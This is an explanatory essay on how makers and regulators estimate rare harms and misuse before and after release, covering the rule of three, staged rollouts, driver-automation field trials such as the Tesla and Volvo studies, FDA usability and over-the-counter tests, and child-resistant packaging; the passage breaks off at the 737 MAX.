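If an event has happened to none of n people, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. Doctors use this shortcut, called the "rule of three", which follows from the same formula. The limit is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no events in n people is only 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole surgery. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but a patient might reasonably want better odds. The rule is meant for groups of more than 30 people, though it is still fairly accurate for smaller ones. For example, none of the 19 manual drivers in Wiggerich's track study hit the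 target. The rule gives an upper limit of 16% for their true crash rate, and the exact formula gives 15%.

A study can report no harm because it didn't search well enough to find any. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Some harms also happen without the product. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller that planned to enroll 1,250 patients. If none had liver trouble, the researchers could have put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in a group that size even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size. A company looking for mental health crises among a chatbot's users has the same problem, since some of those users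 would have had a crisis anyway.

The upper limit is also not a best guess of the harm rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose one design harmed none of 100 testers and another harmed 100 of 10,000. The upper limit for the first is 3% and the measured rate for the second is 1%, but choosing the second on those numbers alone would be a mistake. The first may be much safer and have the higher figure only because fewer people tested it.

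### The arithmetic of a staged release

Nearly all laboratory studies are too small to detect harms much rarer than one in a thousand. Researchers can try to extrapolate from the queries they have tested to rarer failures, but otherwise a maker has to watch real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists staged release to limited groups of users among the ways to reduce exposure to risk. A stage with more users can reveal rarer harms.

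Suppose a product harms someone once in 50,000 user-weeks, where a user-week is one person using it for one week. A pilot with 1,000 users for two weeks covers 2,000 user-weeks and has a 4% chance of containing even one case. A million users produce about 20 cases in one week. Companies don't hear about every case, though. If a company detects one in ten, it learns of only about two of the 20.

| Stage | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case | Chance of noticing at least one |
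|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users for two weeks | 0.04 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 users for two weeks | 0.4 | 33% | 4% |
| 100,000 users for two weeks | 4 | 98% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 users for one week | 20 | Nearly 100% | 86% |

The small pilot will almost certainly record no cases. By the rule of three, 2,000 user-weeks without a case put the upper limit on the rate at one case in about 670 user-weeks, assuming perfect monitoring. At that rate, a million users would suffer 1,500 cases a week. A pilot of this size with no cases rules out a disaster that affects one user in a hundred each week, but it provides little evidence about rarer harms.

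The company has to accept some harm in order to learn about it. If its monitoring notices one case in ten, an average of ten people are harmed for each case it sees. To be 95% sure of noticing at least one case, it needs a release large enough that about 30 are expected. These numbers are the same for a rarer harm, which only takes longer to reach them. Releasing the product more slowly doesn't reduce them, but better monitoring does. If the company noticed every case, a release expected to cause about three would be enough.

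Small stages limit the harm done while the company responds. Suppose the company needs two weeks to investigate the first report and fix the product. With a million users, about 40 more people are harmed in that time. With 10,000 users, the expected number is 0.4. But a company with 10,000 users will wait about a year, on average, for the first report.

Software companies have long released updates in steps, often without calculating how large each step should be. According to *SQR* (2018), a paper on online experiments, staff at LinkedIn chose more than 300 different sequences of steps in 2015. They used four steps per experiment on average, and most steps took about six days.

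Some researchers have proposed algorithms to replace this guesswork. The algorithm in *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) starts with a fixed budget for harm. At each stage, it releases the update to as many users as it can while keeping a low chance of exhausting the remaining budget. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) gives the example of a company that doesn't want more than 1,000 users to lose trips. The system uses the results so far to calculate how many more people can safely receive the feature, up to half of all users. A separate calculation governs the release to everyone.

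These methods suit harms that show up quickly in a company's data, such as lost trips. They help much less with a harm that occurs once in 50,000 user-weeks and mostly goes unnoticed. The early stages would yield almost no evidence about it, so the size of the next stage would depend mainly on the company's initial assumptions.

### Problems that more participants cannot fix

All these calculations assume that the people in the test resemble the people who will use the product, but volunteers often don't. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) explain in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that people who volunteer for drug studies may be unusually health-conscious, or unusually ill because other treatments have failed them. Volunteer bias can therefore make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is. Randomly assigning volunteers to the product or a comparison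 group makes the comparison fair, but the volunteers still differ from the people who will use the product.

Suppose that 5% of a product's eventual customers have a 20% chance of misusing it dangerously, while the rest have a 0.1% chance. The overall rate is 1.1%. If nobody from that 5% joins the pilot, the company will measure about 0.1%. Enlarging the pilot without including them will make the company more confident in the wrong number.

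Careful recruitment helps. EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research council, recommends that customer studies take account of age, gender, social and cultural background, and experience with automation or computers. Westerhuis and colleagues consider testing only drivers with relatively weak skills, but admit that this group is hard to define. It would probably reveal more problems than a cross-section of drivers, but its failure rate would not be an estimate for the whole population.

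The arithmetic also treats a million people using a product for one week as equivalent to 20,000 people using it for 50 weeks. But a harm that takes three months of use to develop, such as a gradual loss of driving skill, would not appear among the million people. To detect it, the company has to follow the same people for longer, however many it has.

The formulas also assume that p stays the same after launch. But hostile users change their methods, and one who finds a way around a safeguard can publish it for thousands of others. Pilot participants have more reason to behave than anonymous customers do, because the company has selected them and can often identify them. Even a very large pilot measures only misuse by methods that its participants knew and were willing to try.

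## Watching ordinary users for weeks in field trials

In a field trial, researchers lend people a product, such as a car, and record how they treat it once the novelty has worn off. The participants drive to work as usual, sometimes bored or running late, and the researchers don't stage any failures.

Running a trial for weeks matters because people change how they act as they get used to a product, often in ways its designers did not want. Psychologists call this "behavioural adaptation". A driver may take her hands off the wheel to find out what happens, learn which small movement silences the warning, and after ten uneventful commutes start reading her messages.

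### How a field trial works

A good example of the design is the trial of adaptive cruise control that Fancher and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran in 1996 and 1997 for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Intelligent Cruise Control Field Operational Test* (1998) gives the results. The researchers fitted ten Chrysler saloons with an infrared sensor that measured the distance to the vehicle ahead. The system could ease off the throttle and change down a gear, but it could not brake.

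The researchers invited members of the public at random and lent the cars to 108 of them, 84 for two weeks and 24 for five. Participants drove wherever and whenever they liked. For the first week they drove without the new system, either manually or with ordinary cruise control. This baseline let the researchers compare each driver with and without the system, which is useful because drivers vary so much. Once the system was available, some drivers used it for less than a fifth of the miles on which it could work, and others for nearly all of them.

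Instruments in the cars logged speed, braking and distance to other vehicles, and participants filled in questionnaires. Researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether the driver was watching the road, so later trials added cameras pointed at the driver. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study of Tesla drivers, trained annotators went through the relevant clips frame by frame and labeled where the driver was looking, how many hands were on the wheel and what else the driver was doing. A second annotator checked 30% of the clips, and a third person checked another 10%.

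Even careful annotators cannot always tell where a driver is looking, because the video may be too dark or sunglasses may hide the driver's eyes. The Tesla study recorded 16 occasions when the car locked a driver out of the automation for ignoring its warnings, and annotators could not code where the driver was looking in 11 of them.

The last step is to compare early and late behaviour. In Michigan, people learned to use adaptive cruise control within hours or days and settled into stable habits within a few weeks. Most liked it very much. They tended to stay farther behind the car ahead than when they drove manually, and many drove less aggressively.

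Drivers also learned to wait when a gap began to close, to see whether the system would deal with it. If they did have to brake, they slowed down about twice as sharply as when they braked out of ordinary cruise control. Fancher and colleagues suspected that some drivers were relaxing because they had come to treat the feel of the car slowing down as a general alarm, although the sensor covered only a narrow area ahead. They could not tell from their data whether drivers were watching the road less, and recommended further research on this.

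Nobody crashed in about 35,000 miles of driving with the system on, but this is very weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the crash rate is one in about 11,700 miles, while American drivers typically cover several hundred thousand miles between crashes reported to the police. *Safety Benefits Estimation of an Intelligent Cruise Control System* (1999) used data from the trial in computer simulations of two situations that lead to rear-end crashes, and estimated the system's effectiveness at about 17%. Such simulations depend on how attentive they assume the driver to be, so the researchers' doubt about vigilance matters a good deal.

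### Google's commuters

In the autumn of 2012, Google decided that its self-driving software was good enough for people outside the development team to try. Waymo, the company that Google's car project later became, describes the trial in *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers, all Google employees, used the project's Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. They drove onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane, and then switched on the automation.

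Google told the people testing its semi-autonomous car that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time, ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that cameras would film them. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, Google also warned them it would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules.

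The employees who tested the cars loved them. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. Chris Urmson, who ran the project, told a conference about a Porsche owner who had thought the idea stupid but then did not want to give the car back. Urmson said 140 employees had tested the cars by then, Fortune (2016) reported.

The video was less encouraging. One man turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Others texted or put on makeup. One fell asleep at about 55 miles per hour, according to Business Insider. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2019 that this made the company end the trial, only a few weeks after it had started.

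Google considered features that would keep drivers engaged, but it doesn't report testing any. It decided instead to build cars that never need a human to take over. Krafcik called the videos "pretty scary" when the company first showed them to the public in 2017. In Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*, he said the company made this decision because people find it hard to take over when they no longer know what is going on around them. Waymo also cites an NHTSA study in which some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and regain control, enough time for a car at motorway speed to travel more than a quarter of a mile.

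The accounts differ slightly. Krafcik dated the filmed tests to 2013, and the company's 2015 article does not mention the sleeping driver. More importantly, Google has given no figures for how many of the employees misbehaved or how often. It also had another reason for its decision, since a car that needs no driver can carry people who cannot drive. By 2015 it was also competing with carmakers that had chosen supervised automation.

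Even without a precise rate, a driver falling asleep at 55 miles per hour would worry me, and it worried Google. The volunteers also had more reason to behave than customers would, because they worked for the company filming them. But Google tried only rules and cameras, so the trial did not show whether a car that reacts to inattention could keep people watching the road.

### Four weeks with a Volvo

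Two later studies examined that question with cars already on sale. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, ran them with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

For the first, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvo S90s to 29 commuters around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, Volvo's supervised automation, which told drivers to steer if it detected no hands on the wheel for some time. Participants had about 90 minutes of training and then drove as they normally would.

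Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both. Analysts recorded how much of the time drivers on motorways and similar roads were doing something that took their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone:

| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
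|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12% | 17% | 6% | 19% |
| B (10 drivers) | 13% | 10% | 7% | 25% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15% | 19% | 32% | 34% |

In the first two weeks, the drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second half of the month, distraction with Pilot Assist had more than tripled in both groups and was higher than in manual driving. A company that had stopped the trial after two weeks might have concluded that its product made people more careful.

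However, the drivers in groups A and B used Pilot Assist very little. In weeks three and four, all ten drivers in group B together used it for little more than half an hour on the roads that the researchers analysed, and group A used it for about an hour. With so little data, one driver taking a long time to eat a sandwich could noticeably change such a percentage. The increase was statistically significant in group B but not in group A. I trust the direction of the change more than its size, especially since an earlier analysis of group A's drivers is one of the reasons researchers expected an increase.

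Group C used the system far more and was distracted about a third of the time from the start. The new software may have made these drivers more confident, but Reagan and colleagues had also changed the training and the recruitment rules, the latter to find people who drove more on highways. Groups A and B heard a lot about the system's limitations, while Group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it first. Nobody can tell which of these changes mattered, but anyone planning a field trial should assume that the briefing can influence the result.

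However, Loveday (2021) reported on an earlier IIHS study suggesting that systems like these may make drivers more aware.

### Learning to satisfy the warning

The second study lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each had the car for a month, and together they drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. At that time, Autopilot monitored attention by checking for a slight turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, the display showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, the car played sounds, then finally slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

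Mueller and colleagues counted 3,858 of these alerts, 98% of which stopped at the silent first stage. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage alerts per mile rose 26%, while the rate of alerts that escalated fell 64%.

The camera footage revealed a problem behind the second number, which Tesla's engineers could easily have taken for good news if they had only the car's logs. Around the alerts, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things as the weeks passed. They had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week, but only 43% in the fourth. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car would escalate, and they nudged the wheel just in time, some with a knee.

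In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". The design encouraged this. When an alarm goes off even though people are obeying the rule, they learn to deal with the alarm, and about half of the first-stage alerts appeared while the driver already had a hand on the wheel.

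The warnings changed behaviour quickly, which Mueller and colleagues take as a sign that better warnings could teach safer habits. Drivers may also accept stricter measures. In IIHS's survey of owners, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, most respondents said a lockout would make them feel safer once someone had explained its purpose.

Fourteen drivers, 12 of them men, are too few to estimate how common any of this is among Tesla owners. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The cars also ran 12 versions of Tesla's software during the project, and the researchers did not try to separate the effects of the updates from those of experience. Still, a month of driving revealed a way to defeat the safeguard, which an hour on a test track would probably have missed.

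### A collision warning system on four airliners

Airlines tested the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II, in small steps. The system picks up signals from nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. In 1981, J. Lynn Helms, then head of the Federal Aviation Administration, promised to crawl with it first, "then walk, then jog, then run".

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, described the early steps in its 1989 *TCAS Development and the Federal Role*. For a few months in 1981 and 1982, two Piedmont Airlines jets carried the equipment on scheduled flights, but the pilots could not see its output, so engineers could check the alerts without the risk that a crew would act on a bad one. In 1987, pilots on a single Piedmont jet could see the display but could use it only when they could also see out of the window.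 United and Northwest then ran "limited installation programs", each fitting nearly finished units to two aircraft and using them in normal service.

Pilots liked TCAS II but got too many alerts, a problem the trials revealed in time to work on it. United's evaluators found that the system greatly improved safety, but they wanted changes to its logic to stop disruptive and unnecessary instructions.

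Four aircraft were too few to show what would happen when nearly every airliner had the system. It was unclear how air traffic controllers would cope with pilots who suddenly left their assigned altitude, and whether pilots would grow complacent or start manoeuvring on the basis of the traffic display alone. Before United's trial began, Congress had ordered airlines to install TCAS II by the end of 1991. *Implementing TCAS*, the second part of the Office's report, warned that the equipped share of the fleet might jump from under 10% to over 80% within a year, too fast for anyone to learn from the early installations. The Office recommended equipping 15 to 30% of the fleet in 1990 and studying the results.

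One precedent is a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. In 1974, the FAA gave airlines a year to install it. Early versions produced so many false alarms that pilots lost confidence in them. Crashes of this kind still became much rarer, but some later ones happened because pilots had ignored the warning or switched it off.

Congress then passed a new law that changed the schedule and, according to *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) Transition Program*, ordered an evaluation in regular service. By 1992, about 70% of American airliners had TCAS II, and Flight Safety Foundation (1992) summarised the first results. In answers from 2,400 pilots and 1,700 controllers, the FAA counted 359 cases of unnecessary instructions to pilots following normal procedures and 86 cases in which pilots strayed more than 1,000 feet from their altitude.

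Some of those deviations came from a misunderstanding that nobody seems to have noticed in the smaller trials. Evidence suggested that some pilots took "climb" to mean climbing to the next legal altitude, 1,000 feet up, when a much smaller change would do. The surveys also exaggerated the problem. Investigators analysed 23 of the deviations that pilots or controllers had reported as over 1,000 feet and found that only five were, so questionnaires are a poor substitute for recordings.

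Controllers complained much more than pilots did, and some wanted the instructions switched off. The controllers had not been part of the cockpit trials. In a 1993 letter, the NTSB, which investigates American air accidents, suggested that many of their complaints might have arisen because the FAA had not trained them before installation began. Researchers who watch only a product's buyers in a field trial can overlook the people who have to work around it. By 1992 there was also evidence that TCAS II had prevented several mid-air collisions, so a longer wait for better data would have led to more deaths.

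### Tesla's customers as testers

Companies that can update a product remotely can skip the loan cars and test on people who have already bought it. Tesla did this with "Full Self-Driving", which extends its automation from motorways to city streets but still requires the driver to supervise. In October 2020, it sent a beta version to a small group of customers. In 2021, it let other buyers of the feature apply and selected them by a "Safety Score", which the car calculated from hard braking, sharp turns, following too closely, collision warnings and how often Autopilot had shut itself off because the driver ignored its warnings. Drivers with perfect scores got the beta first. Tesla then lowered the required score, and in November 2022 it opened the beta to every buyer in North America.

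The score was better than no selection, but it mostly measured how smoothly someone drove by hand, over a period that could be as short as a week. Applicants also knew they were being watched and what they stood to gain. Someone who drives gently may still get bored supervising the system a month later, as the Volvo study suggests. Careful volunteers are also a poor sample of later customers.

The best public evidence about misuse concerns Autopilot, which Tesla had been selling for years when NHTSA began investigating it in 2021. By 2024, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Fourteen people died in these crashes. In 109 of them, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver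 would have been able to see the hazard. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten seconds in 19. Where data existed, most drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

The drivers had met Tesla's criteria for paying attention and crashed anyway. Anyone who had seen 14 people learn to nudge the wheel in time would have feared such crashes.

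NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that a weak system for checking drivers' engagement, combined with automation that did much of the driving, "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". The agency found that such misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, and noted that the system discouraged drivers from taking part by switching off its steering when they tried to adjust the course. Tesla was an outlier among the carmakers NHTSA compared, but others also had weak safeguards. When IIHS rated 14 partial-automation systems in 2024, it found only one adequate, according to Fortune (2024).

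In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them software with stronger warnings, though it said it disagreed with NHTSA. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months* (2024), the agency opened a new inquiry four months later into whether the fix worked, partly because of 20 crashes in cars that had received it. Quartz reported that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

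Regulators still work this way, relying on customers' crashes as evidence and remote updates as the fix. Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) reported that the agency had closed a separate inquiry into a feature that brings a parked car to its owner. Tesla had sent out six updates to improve the feature. NHTSA said closing the case did not mean the feature had no safety defect.

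NHTSA's review of Autopilot counted 75 crashes with the Full Self-Driving beta, one of them fatal. Sixty of these came from the last year of the review. Far more people were using the beta by then, and NHTSA had changed how it collected cases, so the increase does not mean that the beta had become more dangerous.

A maker can learn more about rare events from hundreds of thousands of customers than from 14 borrowers, but it often learns only about the most severe ones. NHTSA found that Tesla largely received crash data from its cars only when an airbag or similar device went off, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that American police record. The agency knew of Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no such data.

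### People who never agreed to take part

Tesla's beta testers chose to take part, but the people around them did not. In March 2023, a Tesla at highway speed hit a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina, and NHTSA included the crash in its investigation of Autopilot. Medical researchers need the consent of anyone they expose to an experimental treatment, but pedestrians and other drivers have no comparable chance to refuse, and they get none of the convenience.

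Defenders of road testing reply, largely correctly, that only real roads contain the situations that matter. Nobody could have found the knee on the steering wheel by simulation alone, and the Office of Technology Assessment argued similarly that some effects of TCAS II would stay unknown until many aircraft had the system. Delay also means more deaths if the product does prevent crashes. Other road users never consented to sharing the road with learner drivers either.

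But learners have to pass tests and, in many places, sit beside an experienced driver, so the comparison supports road testing under public rules more than testing on whoever buys the car. The need for realism justifies some risk, and the design of the trial determines how large that risk is. Google ended its trial after a few weeks, after seeing on video what its drivers were doing. In Arizona, BMW put a trained safety driver in the passenger seat with a set of pedals. A company that releases a beta to everyone who has paid for it gives up most of this control, and it should have to explain what it will learn that it could not learn from a smaller, supervised trial.

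China has moved towards the stricter view. In April 2025, a few weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi car whose driver assistance had been on until seconds before the crash, the industry ministry told carmakers not to try out driver assistance on customers through remote updates unless they had tested it sufficiently and obtained approval. The ministry also told them not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertising.

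Carmakers can still recruit drivers for approved trials under rules like these, so they can learn how people behave after a month with a product. They will find it harder to detect failures that occur once in millions of miles. Some of those failures will become known only after the government has approved the update and every customer has it.

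## User tests that regulators require before sale

A regulator that requires approval for a product, as China now does for remote updates to driver assistance, must decide what evidence of safe use to accept. Regulators of medical devices, drugs and packaging have long made such decisions. In some cases they expect makers to watch ordinary people use the product, or try to misuse it, before it goes on sale.

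### Medical devices

An infusion pump delivers drugs into a patient's vein, and a nurse who enters the wrong dose can kill the patient even if the pump works correctly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore expects makers of such devices to end development with a human-factors validation test. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes the test in detail.

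Makers first identify the critical tasks, which could seriously harm someone if the user did them wrong or didn't do them. They choose these tasks by how severe the harm could be, because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate.

The maker then recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, enough for a 79% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten. So a device for both nurses and patients needs at least 30 participants. The maker's own employees don't count, except in rare cases, and participants should live in the United States because medical practice and units of measurement differ elsewhere. For a diabetes device, some participants should have the eyesight and nerve damage that diabetes can cause.

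The device and its instructions must be the final versions. Participants should work under the same conditions as real users, including any dim light, simultaneous alarms or constant interruptions. They get the same training as customers, then wait an hour, or sometimes several days, so that they have time to forget some of it. They may consult the instructions, but nobody should tell them to. Unlike the drivers in Gothenburg who tried Volvo's two automated modes, they do not think aloud, because people don't normally do that when they use a device.

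Observers record every error and every close call, in which the user makes a mistake but recovers in time, and afterwards ask the participant what happened. There is no pass mark, but the maker has to find the root cause of each problem and decide whether a design change would remove it. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line that is still attached to the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two other participants say they noticed the same problem but didn't make the error. The maker redesigns the screen and tests it again.

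A maker can't resolve a serious error by adding a warning to the manual or promising more training, unless new test data show that this works. Promising to fix the problem in the next version isn't enough either. These rules are sensible, since a warning is usually the cheapest response and often a weak one. Some errors remain even so. In one FDA example, several users of a blood glucose meter read the warning to disinfect a finger before drawing blood but skip the step because "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept this error, since a redesign would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk.

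The guidance is not legally binding, and makers may satisfy the law in other ways. Many makers don't have to submit a new test. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), in use since August, sorts applications into three categories and calls for new validation results only in the third. That category would include an application to give an implanted pump's controller a touchscreen and new menus, but not one for a new blood lancet that closely resembles those already on sale.

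One of the FDA's examples is software that detects lesions in the gut. If the maker improves the detection algorithm without changing the interface, the FDA accepts a short statement. This saves paperwork but doesn't account for one way over-reliance can grow. A doctor who notices that the software now misses very little may search less carefully herself, even though the screen looks the same.

The FDA also revised its older guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). According to the consultancy Research Collective, the testing process is largely unchanged, but "abnormal use" now means a deliberate violation of normal use that no further reasonable change to the interface could control. This brings the American definition closer to the international one. It also makes it harder to dismiss the hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms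 as a case of abnormal use, because the maker can often reduce excessive alarms.

### Drugs without a doctor

A company that wants to move a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale must show that consumers can use it safely without a doctor, guided only by the packaging. FDA (2023) describes three kinds of study. In a label comprehension study, people answer questions about imaginary patients with the label in front of them. In a self-selection study, people decide whether the drug is right for them. An interviewer asks about their medical history only afterward, because earlier questions would give them hints. In an actual-use trial, people take the drug home and use it, sometimes for months.

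Merck failed such tests with Mevacor, a statin that lowers cholesterol. To decide correctly whether to take it, customers had to know their cholesterol level and judge their risk of heart disease, a condition without symptoms. Fox News' *FDA Panel Nixes OTC Cholesterol Drug Sales* reported that 90% of the people who took Mevacor in simulated sales didn't meet the label's requirements. The FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 against selling it without a prescription. According to MDedge's *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch*, many participants had relied on a doctor's advice, and most of the panel doubted that real customers would consult doctors as much. The trial therefore probably overstated how well customers would choose.

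Merck returned to the FDA in 2007 with a study of almost 1,500 potential customers for over-the-counter Mevacor. Only 16% of those who chose to take the drug did so appropriately, Drug Store News reported. More than 30% of the participants who already took a cholesterol-lowering drug thought Mevacor was suitable for them, and over half of these would have replaced their existing treatment with it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA advisers nix OTC bid* (2007) reported that a quarter of the people who wanted the pill had too low a risk of heart disease to qualify, so they would have faced side effects unnecessarily. The advisers voted 10 to 2 against over-the-counter sale, according to MDedge, and the FDA turned Merck down in January 2008.

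Opill, a daily contraceptive pill, also produced worrying results, but the FDA approved it in 2023. Women with a history of breast cancer should not take it, and women with unexplained bleeding should see a doctor first. In the self-selection study, 1,772 people read the label and said whether the pill was right for them. The FDA's reviewers counted the answers as follows:

| Participant's decision | Suitable user | Unsuitable user |
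|---|---|---|
| Opill is right for me | 1,483 | 67 |
| Opill is not right for me, or unsure | 197 | 25 |

By the FDA reviewers' count, only 25 of the 92 unsuitable users (27%) correctly declined. The company had reported 66 of 78 (85%). The reviewers classed more people as unsuitable. They also objected that the company had counted women who said the pill was right for them but then didn't buy it as correct refusals, since people decline to buy things for many reasons.

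The 67 people who chose wrongly were 73% of those who should have declined Opill, but only 4% of those who wanted it. Among people who wanted Mevacor, 84% chose wrongly, partly because it suited a narrow group, whereas most women of reproductive age can safely take Opill. A regulator needs both Opill percentages, since the 73% measures how often the label failed to stop people who should have declined, while the 4% is a better guide to how many customers would be at risk.

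A separate study tested a later version of the label on 206 women with current or past breast cancer, and 195 of them correctly declined. However, only 5% of these women had limited literacy, while the FDA normally asks for about a third.

In the actual-use trial, 883 people took Opill for up to 24 weeks and recorded each pill in an electronic diary. Laurora, Henrie and colleagues report in *Evaluation of adherence to a daily progestin-only pill* that 747 participants (85%) took it at least 85% of the time. But 261 participants had recorded more pills than they received. The diary accepted entries up to ten days late and kept prompting participants to report whether they had taken another tablet, and they earned money for each day they filled in. The FDA concluded that it could not tell what nearly a third of the participants had taken, and it doubted the other diaries as well.

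Murry (2023), in *Decisional Memorandum*, explains why the FDA approved the pill anyway. Condoms and spermicides, the alternatives available without a prescription, have failure rates of 14 to 28 pregnancies a year per 100 users. The trial suggested a rate of 4.4 for Opill after excluding the impossible diaries, and ordinary use might raise it to 7 or somewhat more. About a third of the participants had been using no contraception. Murry accepted that a few women with hormone-sensitive cancers would probably take the pill and that some might be harmed, but she expected the benefit of preventing many unintended pregnancies to outweigh that harm. The outside advisers had voted unanimously in favour.

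The decision is defensible, because even mediocre use of Opill would be better than what many of its buyers did before. Still, the trial failed to show whether people would take the pill every day, which was its main purpose. Murry says the FDA will expect future companies to show in a preliminary study that participants can fill in the diary correctly.

### Child-resistant packaging

American rules for child-resistant packaging, which date from a 1970 law, require a test in which participants try to get past the product's safeguard. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's protocol uses panels of 50 children aged between 42 and 51 months, who work in pairs in a familiar place, such as their nursery school. A tester gives each child a package and asks them to open it. After five minutes, the tester silently shows any child who hasn't succeeded how to open the package, then says that using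 teeth is allowed and gives the pair another five minutes.

At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% must still have failed at the end. A clear result can end the test after one panel, while a doubtful one leads to another 50 children. For the full ten minutes, the limits are:

| Children tested so far | Openings to pass | Openings that require another panel | Openings to fail |
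|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–5 | 6–14 | 15 or more |
| 100 | 0–15 | 16–24 | 25 or more |
| 150 | 0–25 | 26–34 | 35 or more |
| 200 | 0–40 | None | 41 or more |

The protocol fixes all of these limits in advance.

Adults must also be able to use the package. A panel of 100 people aged 50 to 70 gets five minutes to open and close it, then one minute to do so again, and at least 90% must succeed. Until the 1990s the adult panel was aged 18 to 45, but the Commission raised the ages because people who struggled with the caps were leaving them off or moving the pills to ordinary containers. People work around safeguards that are too hard to use, as drivers did when they learned to silence Tesla's warnings with a knee.

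Only data from real homes, not the panels, can show whether parents become careless because they trust the cap. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that this had happened, and that safety caps had not reduced aspirin poisonings as expected. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Commission, estimated in 1996 that child-resistant packaging for prescription drugs had prevented about 460 child deaths since 1974. Both could be right, since they studied different products.

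### Recruiting experienced drug users

When a new drug acts on the brain and shows signs that people might take it for pleasure, the FDA generally expects a study with recreational drug users, because ordinary patients don't predict well how people will abuse it. Researchers recruit people who have used similar drugs but are not physically dependent on them. To qualify, each person must tell a known drug of abuse from a placebo in a blind test. Participants then take the new drug, the known drug and a placebo on separate occasions, in random order. After each dose they rate how much they like the effect on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral.

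Companies use a similar design to support claims that an opioid tablet deters abuse. Chemists first try to break down the tablet with household tools and solvents, and experienced users then try the result. Purdue Pharma reformulated its painkiller OxyContin in 2010 to make it harder to crush, and tested it on 30 people who had a history of snorting drugs. They liked the crushed new tablet less than the crushed original, but still a good deal. Their peak liking averaged about 80 for the new tablet and 94 for the original.

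A result like this applies only to the kind of abuse tested. The maker of another opioid, Opana ER, also made its tablets harder to crush. After the new tablets went on sale, many users switched from snorting the drug to injecting it, and the FDA linked this to an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C. In 2017, the agency asked the maker to stop selling the drug.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company relies on an assumption about users that nobody has properly tested. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly. The pilots lost control, and 346 people died.

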